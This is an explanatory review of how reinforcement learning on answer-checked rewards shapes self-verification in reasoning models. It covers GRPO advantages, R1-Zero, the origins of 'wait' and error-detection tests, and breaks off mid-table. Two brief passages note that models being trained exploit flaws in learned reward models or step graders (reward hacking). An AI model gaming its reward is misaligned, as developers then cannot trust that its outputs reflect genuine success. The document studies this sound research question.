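# Learned self-verification in reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards

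## How does a reward for correct answers train a model to check its work?

Self-verification is a language model's assessment of its own step or answer, made without outside feedback at that moment. It is common in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The first well-known examples of these models were OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025). On a hard mathematics problem, such a model may write pages of working, interrupt itself with "wait", recheck a line and try another route. Developers train these models largely by having a program compare their final answers with an answer key. The models continue to check their work in ordinary use, when they have no such program or key.

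A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token in a text is. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write, the computer picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the network on a large body of existing text, which produces a base model. Most then tune it on example conversations so that it follows instructions. A base model may already have seen worked solutions in its training text. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its base model's training text included a significant amount of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

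A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its final answer. Each token in the trace becomes part of the input for the next one, which is why a check can affect what the model writes afterward. For example, once the trace contains the words "this cannot be negative", they change the probabilities of all later tokens.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a question, a program called the external verifier scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of training an open language model, introduced the name. For school arithmetic problems, its verifier extracted the last number from the model's answer and compared it with the known result. A match received a reward of 10, and anything else received 0. For instructions such as formatting constraints, a small test checked whether the output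 complied. Earlier practice used a second neural network, called a reward model, to score outputs by predicting what people would prefer.

DeepSeek gave the model a reward of 1 if its answer to a math problem matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and checked programs by running them against test cases. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit flaws in reward models (known as reward hacking) during large-scale training.

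### Writing "wait", checking a step, correcting an error

Suppose a trace contains the line 17 × 24 = 398. If the model next writes "wait", it has produced a revision marker, a word that often introduces a check or a change of approach. If it then works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and adds them to get 408, it has checked the line. If it uses 408 instead of 398 in the steps that follow, it has corrected the error. If it returns to an earlier point and tries a different approach, it has backtracked.

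Each of these can occur without the others. A model can write "wait" and then repeat 398 without checking it. It can redo the multiplication, make the same mistake and say the result is confirmed. It can also check a line without writing a marker such as "wait", or correct a wrong answer by starting over and getting lucky, without finding the mistake.

Words that suggest a model is checking its work are easier to count than actual corrections. DeepSeek tracked ten such words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became much more frequent during training, but this measures only vocabulary. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point in a trace where one of eight reasoning models reached a candidate answer, and compared each candidate with the next. Further reasoning left the answer unchanged in over 90 percent of cases, and turned a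 wrong answer into a right one in mostly under 2 percent. Many of the first candidates were already right, so the low figure doesn't measure how well the models catch errors, but the results do show that re-examining an answer often doesn't lead to a correction.

A marker such as "Wait" can make a check more likely, although it is not itself a check. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that appending "Wait" to a model's erroneous output could prompt a correction the model otherwise omitted. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well.

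### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes several answers, each with its own trace. The answers differ because tokens are sampled at random. DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step and 16 answers per question. The verifier then scores every answer.

Next comes a comparison within the group. Let rᵢ be the score of answer i, m the mean score of the group and s its standard deviation. The advantage of answer i is

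Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The population standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers, would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

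The last part of the step updates the network so that every token in a trace with advantage +1.73 becomes slightly more probable where it occurred, and every token in a trace with advantage −0.58 becomes slightly less probable. To keep the change small, clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has shifted beyond a set range, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. The process then repeats with new questions.

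The advantages depend heavily on how many of the eight answers are right:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A lone correct answer to a hard question produces a large update, as does a lone wrong answer to an easy one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation, but notes a drawback to removing the division: rare successes on hard questions then count for less. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) points out that questions that are far too easy or far too hard therefore weaken the training signal.

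### What the reward leaves out

No term in this calculation rewards checking. The score depends on the final answer and, in DeepSeek's case, also on whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable when the verifier is trustworthy, but as giving no direct information about which intermediate steps were useful. Every token receives the advantage of the whole trace, whether it is part of what *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls "a pivotal deduction or a stylistic filler".

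In one of the two successful traces from the group of eight, the model might have checked a line, found a wrong sign and fixed it. In the other, it might have re-added a column of figures that was already right. Every token in both checks would get +1.73. If the model caught and fixed a real error in a third trace but then made a mistake in the last line, every token in that check would get −0.58, even though the check was as good as the other two.

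Useful checks can still win, because training adds up many such verdicts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out the general case. They divided traces into those with sound reasoning and those without, and assumed that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often. For a large enough group whose scores are not all the same, the average advantage of a sound trace is then positive:

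(share of unsound traces) × (difference in success rates) / (standard deviation of the scores)

The average advantage of an unsound trace is negative, so GRPO favours sound reasoning even though the verifier never evaluates the reasoning. Wen and colleagues apply the same argument to long and short traces to explain why the traces of DeepSeek's model grew longer. The same algebra holds for traces with and without a check. If traces with a check reach the correct answer more often, their average advantage is positive and training makes checking more common.

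An accuracy reward does not directly encourage or discourage checks that have no effect on whether the answer is correct. Such a check is reinforced whenever it appears in a successful trace, but traces that skip it at the same point succeed equally often, so over many samples the updates cancel on average. The reward also doesn't penalize the extra tokens, unless the trace hits the length limit before reaching an answer. Since useful and useless checks often start with the same words and use the same network, reinforcing the useful ones probably reinforces some useless ones too.

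The assumption about success rates can also fail. Wen and colleagues concede that training strengthens flawed reasoning that happens to produce right answers, just as it strengthens any other reasoning that does. In their own training run, on a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the proportion of right answers backed by sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps. Yet after 180 steps, when the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained faulty reasoning. Another language model judged the reasoning, with repeated passes to reduce its mistakes, so the exact proportions are less certain than the pattern.

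Developers could score each reasoning step directly. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with "process supervision", in which a second model grades each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades from that point on. A good check could then earn credit even in a failed trace. But the grader is also a learned model, and the model being trained can exploit its flaws, which is why DeepSeek did not use one for R1. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) likewise attributes the rarity of direct rewards for reasoning to practical difficulties, and suggests that models may learn worse strategies without them. Some newer methods directly reward a model's assessment of its own answer, but plain RLVR does not.

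### When checking pays

Whether traces with a check do succeed more often is a matter of arithmetic, and a simple model brings it out. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let

- p be the chance that the first answer is right,
- h the chance that the check flags a wrong answer,
- r the chance that the model then repairs it,
- f the chance that the check flags a right answer,
- b the chance that the model then spoils it.

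Checking gains (1 − p)hr by rescuing wrong answers and loses pfb by ruining right ones. The net gain in accuracy is

(1 − p)hr − pfb

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then checks its work. The check flags half of the wrong answers (h = 0.5), and the model repairs 60 percent of those (r = 0.6). The check also flags 10 percent of the right answers (f = 0.1), and the model spoils half of those (b = 0.5). If 600 first attempts are right, the model repairs 120 answers and spoils 30, so accuracy rises from 60 to 69 percent. If 900 are right, it repairs 30 and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 percent. The check is equally reliable in both cases, but the second has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to spoil.

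With these numbers, the break-even point is a first-attempt accuracy of six in seven, about 86 percent. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) generalizes the calculation to any operation that revises an answer. Its correction rate corresponds to hr and its corruption rate to fb. To break even, the correction rate must be at least p / (1 − p) times the corruption rate, and this relation is exact whatever causes the changes. The multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75 percent and 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent, an operation that spoils more than one right answer in nineteen lowers accuracy overall, even if it repairs every wrong one.

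Reitich's experiments show that a single accuracy figure can hide both corrections and new errors. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solved the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing each other's worked solutions. Mistral's solutions helped Llama fix 32 wrong answers but led it to abandon 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. With Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 answers and lost 10, and its accuracy rose from 35 to 85 percent. The help came from another model, but self-verification can also be measured by counting wrong answers fixed and right answers lost.

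Repeated revision does not raise the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated revision of the answer to a single question, with fixed chances of keeping a right answer and of correcting a wrong one. The probability of being right settles at a level that depends only on those two chances. With the numbers above, that level is again six in seven. The probability moves towards this level from wherever it starts, so revision makes a model less accurate if it starts above it.

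The simple model's five constants vary in real models, and hard questions probably lower p, h and r together. Flagging and repairing are separate abilities, as the simple model assumes, but real models can also repair errors they have not flagged, which the simple model does not allow. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports that models detected 10 to 82 percent of their errors, and that detection did not predict success at correcting them. Anthropic's Claude detected 10 percent and corrected 29 percent, so it must have corrected some errors without detecting them, perhaps by solving the problem afresh.

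*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports the opposite weakness, in correcting errors rather than detecting them. Three models revised their answers to multiple-choice questions with guidance from an oracle (a source that knows the right answers). They kept at least 97 percent of their right answers but corrected only 17, 17 and 37 percent of their wrong ones, while a random new guess would have corrected 33 percent. Better detection alone would have helped these models little, because their main limitation was in correcting errors.

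GRPO also responds to the gain from checking. Suppose half the traces on a question contain a check, and 69 percent of those succeed against 60 percent of the rest. By the formula from Wen and colleagues, a trace with a check has an average advantage of about +0.09, while any individual trace gets +0.74 if it is right and −1.35 if it is wrong. The average preference for checking is small compared with this variation, so it emerges only over a large number of traces. DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero, the version with no fine-tuning on example solutions, had 10,400 steps of 512 traces each, or about 5.3 million traces. On the easier question, where checking lowers accuracy by 0.015, a trace with a check has an average advantage of only about −0.02, so in this example training discourages the harmful check less strongly than it encourages the helpful one.

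### A standard of its own, or an imitation

The same report from DeepSeek supports two different accounts of the result. In the abstract, DeepSeek describes the "emergent development" of self-reflection and verification. In the supplement, it writes that the vivid reasoning users see mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on conversational, first-person traces chosen to include reflection and verification. The caution applies to R1 and not R1-Zero, which had no such examples, but it raises the question of how much of the checking in either model came from the reward.

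On one reading, the model has learned a standard of its own. When it checks a line, it applies the rules of arithmetic, the conditions in the question, or some other test it can run itself. A line that fails counts as an error by that standard and changes what the model does next, whether or not a grading program would have marked the answer wrong.

On the other reading, the model imitates the verifier that trained it. Training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that came before high scores, including checks. Under this reading, an apparent judgement is a prediction of what the verifier, no longer present, would decide, or text that only has the form of a check. GRPO is consistent with either reading because its updates depend on how often whole traces succeed, not on why a check helped.

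## Did reinforcement learning create the checking, or was it already there?

The best-known evidence that reward alone can produce self-verification comes from R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any example solutions, an approach called zero-RL. If R1-Zero checks its work and V3-Base does not, that would suggest the reward caused the checking. Later work has questioned both conditions, since V3-Base already did some checking and R1-Zero's traces may have grown longer partly for reasons unrelated to checking.

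### What changed in R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the final accuracy to 86.7 percent. The traces grew longer throughout training, and the ten reflective words that DeepSeek tracked became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

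DeepSeek illustrates the change with a trace from partway through the run. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and correctly reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. Squaring can add solutions that the original equation does not have, so checking is worthwhile here. But the printed trace only repeats the first squaring and stops before an answer. It shows the model changing course, but not finding or fixing an error.

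The late spike in "wait" has a second possible cause. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum trace length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and length to that change. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek did not adjust its word counts for length. If the model writes "wait" at the same rate, a trace twice as long contains twice as many. The higher limit also let the model finish some traces that the old limit would have cut off, so long traces full of checks could now earn a reward. Both effects could have enlarged the spike, but neither explains why the word first appeared thousands of steps earlier.

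### Longer traces without better checking

GRPO may itself encourage length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form of the algorithm that divides each trace's contribution by its number of tokens. In a group with two right answers and six wrong ones, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token receives a thousandth of that penalty in a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens, but only a four-thousandth in one of 4,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token in a long wrong trace less strongly than each token in a short one. Among right answers, the same division favours short traces.

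This matters for self-verification because checking takes tokens. A failed trace with several pages of rechecking would receive a smaller penalty per token than a short failed one, even if none of the rechecking helped.

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that drops division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method. Traces grew in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward began to level off, traces kept growing under ordinary GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their length. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

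It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each trace as a whole and does not divide by length. The direction of the effect also varies between experiments. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 104 billion parameters and found that traces stayed the same length when the training formula divided by length, and grew when every token counted equally. Answers also kept getting longer on easy questions that the model already got right on its first attempt. The two teams disagree about which formula lengthens traces, but the formula made a large difference in both experiments, so a growing trace is weak evidence that a model is checking more.

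### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Earlier critics had pointed out that the base models used in attempts to reproduce R1-Zero already wrote reflective phrases. Nobody had tested R1-Zero's own base model, V3-Base, so Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 competition mathematics questions with R1-Zero's prompt. They counted reflections by comparing a keyword search with another language model's judgement, and found a fair number. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, though its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

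V3-Base was also the least likely of the tested models to answer a question without a prompt template, which suggests that it had little training in answering questions. But its training text included reasoning and some answers from OpenAI's models. The model produced reflections before any reinforcement learning, but it may have learned to do so from examples in that text.

Essential AI, a research company, studied an earlier stage of training in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). It planted errors in worked reasoning and tested whether checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, could still reach the right answer. Some self-correction appeared during pretraining and improved as it continued.

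Reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that is rare in the base model. Suppose a base model makes a useful check in one trace out of 1,000. Over R1-Zero's 5.3 million traces, about 5,300 would include one even if the rate never rose. Each success makes the next more likely, so the behaviour could be common by the end of training. Someone who read only a few hundred traces from the base model would probably conclude that training had created it. If the base model never produces the check, training can't reinforce it directly, although strengthening related steps could still make it more likely.

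### An experiment with Countdown

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning affects the outcome of training. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO.

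Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30. Another language model labelled four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A Llama with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one, but still backtracked little. As Qwen's scores rose during training, it verified and backtracked more, while the small Llama did little of either throughout.

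That comparison alone cannot isolate the cause because the two models differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's starting behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it briefly on Countdown traces written by Anthropic's Claude, a step they call priming. In a separate experiment, they continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages that a Qwen model had rewritten into a common format.

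| What Llama received first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30 percent |
| Traces with all four behaviours | Large improvement, comparable with Qwen |
| Backtracking only | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and verification | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and subgoals | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and working backwards | Large improvement |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
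| Empty reasoning | About 30 to 35 percent |
| Placeholder tokens, matched in length | About 30 to 35 percent |
| Web text rich in the behaviours | Comparable with Qwen |
| Web text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

The placeholder condition rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Llama only needed to get used to writing longer answers. Priming with empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with. The web-text conditions show that the examples need not come from Countdown. Both web-text sets contained 8.3 million tokens and were rewritten in the same way, so neither the format nor the amount of mathematics explains the difference in their results.

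The wrong-solution condition gives the most direct evidence of where checking comes from. Llama could learn from traces that reached wrong answers how to test a candidate answer and abandon it, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the uses of that habit that led to correct answers. Although the example solutions were wrong, the verifier still scored answers correctly during reinforcement learning, unlike in experiments with random or wrong rewards.

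Reinforcement learning also strengthened some behaviours and weakened others. After Llama was primed with all four, it backtracked and verified more as training went on, but set subgoals and worked backwards less. Each of the two that declined persisted, however, when the priming examples had paired it only with backtracking.

The experiment cannot show whether verification alone would have been enough, because every behavioural priming set included backtracking. The main comparison also covers only two small models on one puzzle, where trying and rejecting candidates is an obvious way to succeed. Still, the experiment changed the models' starting behaviour, so it gives causal evidence that this behaviour affects what models can learn through reinforcement learning. Llama improved little over 250 steps of training with a correctness reward unless it had first been primed with examples.

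Earlier in training, Qwen commented on failed attempts with verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Late in training, it dropped these comments but still tested one combination after another until it reached the target.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted its uses per 1,000 tokens in answers to competition mathematics problems and treated any rate below 0.05 as near absence. Their survey covers 120 finished models and includes 18 zero-RL runs from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. All nine base models lacked the word before RL.

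In 17 of the 18 runs, the word "wait" stayed nearly absent while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Another model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from the same base on R1's traces, wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, which would come to about 7,700 times in the same amount of text.

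Part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's accuracy gain comes from adapting to the prompt template, because its base model scores badly with the one used in that comparison. Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five benchmarks with no template and 0.0 percent with R1's. This template effect changes estimates of how much reasoning the runs added, but not the finding that models can reach high accuracy without writing "wait".

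The result also did not depend much on how Kou and colleagues counted. They excluded released models that fell below half their published accuracy or often ran out of space, a rule they adopted after seeing some poor scores. The count is 22 of 23 without this rule, and 15 of 17 with a stricter threshold of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens.

The one exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, usually to introduce a correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Other random samples gave rates between 0.14 and 0.18, still well above the threshold. The same recipe applied to a larger Qwen3 base did not cross the threshold, and neither had the team's own GRPO run from Qwen3-4B-Base by its end. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in this base because a late stage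 of Qwen3's pretraining contained extra reasoning and synthetic text. Zero-RL can therefore raise "wait" from almost nothing, though it seldom does.

Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training text. OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows this because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. During ordinary pretraining, the model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage on selected text that in this case included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Of 14 models whose base lacked the word, 13 acquired it when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces. The remaining model began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

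These comparisons show at which stage of training "wait" appeared, but not which documents were responsible. It is also becoming harder to test whether reinforcement learning introduces the word, because all four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues measured already used it.

### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

Reinforcement learning can make a base model that already uses "wait" use it much more often, but the effect depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model. During OLMo-3's zero-RL run, the rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 12.4. The base model of MiMo, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, started at 4.95, and its zero-RL version reached 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the word became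 slightly less common.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not normally use "wait", to use the word by training it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with it. The model then wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never used the word in about 3.1 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

The length limit could have caused the drop, because almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit it and received no reward. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Even among answers that finished, the checking rate fell from 7.45 to below 0.01. Checking also disappeared when the team seeded it with only 64 traces. When the team seeded the neutral opener "Next," instead, it kept about 12 percent of its original rate.

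This erasure is consistent with how the reward works. In the planted examples, "wait" only opened a sentence in a correct solution and did not necessarily introduce a useful check, so the reward did not favor keeping it. The experiment shows that training can discard the word, but it cannot show what happens to a word that reliably introduces useful checks.

In OLMo-3, the surviving word, "wait", also changed form. The share of its occurrences written in the standard form "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 88.9 percent before zero-RL to 37.5 percent afterwards. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and sentences that opened with the word shrank from 11.8 to 6.1 words on average. On one problem that the model solved at each stage, the base wrote "wait" 10 times and the final version wrote it 36 times in an only slightly longer trace. The base used it to ask "Wait,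 is that correct?", while the final version also used it for remarks like "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

### Is "wait" a better alarm after training?

Examples like "Wait, 2 is 2/1" suggest that "wait" has lost its connection with errors, as Kou and colleagues had predicted before running their main tests. They tested this with injected errors, which are mistakes that researchers place in a trace. For each problem, they prepared a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and the team recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences.

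A model that says "wait" after everything will catch every error, so the share of errors it flags is not enough. The test needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of erroneous passages followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct passages followed by one. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

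Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about +1 and 16 percent about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and it is zero if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion, c, measures how readily the marker appears, and a lower criterion means it appears more often after both errors and correct steps.

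| OLMo-3 zero-RL | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an injected error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ for "wait" | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c for "wait" | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Any revision marker after correct steps | 34.7% | 37.8% |
| d′ for any revision marker | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| c for any revision marker | 0.11 | −0.24 |

The prediction was wrong. "Wait" became more common after correct steps, but the increase was much larger after errors. For revision markers in general, sensitivity nearly doubled, with a 95 percent interval of 0.97 to 1.24 for the final value, and the threshold for producing them fell.

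A model can be quick to write "wait" and still write it mostly after correct steps. Suppose, for illustration, that one step in ten contains an error. At the rates in the table, about 21 percent of "waits" before training would follow an error, compared with about 24 percent after training.

A correctness reward might be expected to produce this shift. A model often loses its reward when it misses an error, while an unnecessary check only uses extra tokens unless it spoils a right answer, so flagging errors more readily should earn more reward. This explanation is an inference, and the change did not appear in every model. In one OLMo-3 model that had already gone through fine-tuning on traces and preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, reinforcement learning raised d′ only from 0.82 to 1.02. In a 32-billion-parameter version, d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.86,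 which is within the margin of error.

The test covers only planted arithmetic mistakes, and it counts a marker even when no correction follows. Kou and colleagues looked for actual revisions in a blind audit, in which expert annotators labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3. The weighted share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3 percent in the base model to 15.9 percent late in training, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 36 percent.

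The audit also showed that language models used as judges can miscount these behaviours, a problem for much of the evidence in this debate. On the same sentences, one model judge overcounted revisions in the base model's output, so its labels showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent. A second judge's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did. Model judges also produced the behaviour counts of Gandhi and colleagues and part of the reflection counts of Liu and colleagues. Similar errors there would make a base model look more reflective than it is. Gandhi's accuracy results do not depend on a judge, so they are more reliable.

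Another test was inconclusive. The team inserted "Wait," after a correct step to see whether the word made the model revise. A judge reported more revisions after "Wait," than after "Next,", and a larger effect late in training, but it agreed poorly with human annotators. The alternative was an automatic check for changed values, and most of the cases it flagged were false positives.

### Reports that training adds checking

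In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models from several families. They reported growing verification in small models outside the Qwen family, which is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that Llama-like models lack the ingredients for it. They also found that keyword counts and judged behaviour diverged. Kou and colleagues later examined one of the resulting models, Mistral-Small-24B, whose accuracy had risen from 21.4 to 75.8 percent. It wrote "wait" only seven times in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine uses were "But wait!" after the final answer. If verification did increase in that model, the usual keyword did not reflect it.

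Models trained with RLSP, a method from 2025, were also reported to backtrack and verify their work after reinforcement learning. RLSP rewards exploration, such as taking more intermediate steps, as well as correct answers. The result is therefore better evidence of what rewarding longer reasoning can encourage than of the effect of rewarding correctness alone.

Tang and colleagues make the boldest claim. They trained a trillion-parameter model by zero-RL and report that self-verification appeared spontaneously, along with numbered steps and parallel lines of reasoning. In one sample trace, the model derives a formula in probability theory and then, without using the word "wait", checks it by substituting zero for both variables, which must give 1 for any correct formula of that type. This is a real but incomplete check, because some wrong formulas would also pass it.

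Scale seems to have mattered, since the team needed a hand-designed reward to bring out self-verification and structured formatting in their 104-billion-parameter model but not in the larger one. Kou and colleagues tested zero-RL only on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out a different outcome at a trillion parameters. V3-Base, with well over 600 billion, is also outside their range.

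But Tang and colleagues did not report how often their base model checked its work before training, so "spontaneous" could mean that the checking was new or that it became more frequent. Their account suggests it became more frequent. They trace the model's exclamations and jokes to internet forums in its pretraining text, and they write that reinforcement learning cannot supply concepts or proof techniques missing from that text. They also designed the loss in their first stage to favour longer answers.

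### Extending a model or sharpening it

The argument about checking is part of a wider dispute over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use its old ones more reliably. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.2 percent but a pass@1024 of about 87 percent. Training that raises its pass@1 to 60 percent raises its pass@1024 only to nearly 100 percent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that several trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them with many. They concluded that RLVR mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has. *ProRL* (2025) replied that longer training can extend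 the set of problems a model solves.

In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter run, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening. The early rise is evidence against pure sharpening in that run, but pass@1024 scores whole solutions, so it cannot show that self-verification was among the things discovered.

### The word, the behaviour and its accuracy

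The word "wait" mostly comes from the base model. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, zero-RL almost never introduces it, and General-Reasoner is the only clear exception. R1-Zero probably got it from its base model too, since V3-Base wrote it before any reinforcement learning, but nobody has published V3-Base's rate in a form comparable with the later counts. The spike DeepSeek reported is better evidence that reinforcement learning made the word more frequent than that it introduced the word.

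Some checking and self-correction exist before reinforcement learning, and the Countdown experiments show that their presence at the start can determine whether training succeeds. Reinforcement learning then makes useful forms more frequent and removes others. Nobody has yet shown it producing self-verification in a base model where measurements had found none. A trillion-parameter training run could change that if it included proper counts of self-verification in its base model.

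The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to checking concerns accuracy, meaning how well the markers track errors. OLMo-3's markers distinguished planted mistakes from correct steps much better after zero-RL than after pretraining alone. This evidence comes from one training run and one kind of error, and the two OLMo-3 models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning showed little or no such gain.

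## Do the checks in a reasoning trace catch errors?

Reinforcement learning made "wait" a better signal of planted errors in OLMo-3, but the signal is useful only if it leads to a better answer. To look for that effect, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) labelled over a million traces by whether the model changed course partway through, and compared how often each group ended in a right answer.

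Most of the traces came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate copy with GRPO for each of three tasks: mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the traces, counting a change of course only if the trace contained both a cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a real revision, such as rejecting a candidate or switching methods. Doubtful cases counted as no change.

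This definition leaves out most checking. A check that confirms a line doesn't count, because it revises nothing. Fixing an arithmetic slip may not count either, because the human annotators who validated GPT-4o's labels were told to ignore small fixes. The labels capture something closer to backtracking than to self-verification in general.

| Task | Traces with a change of course | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
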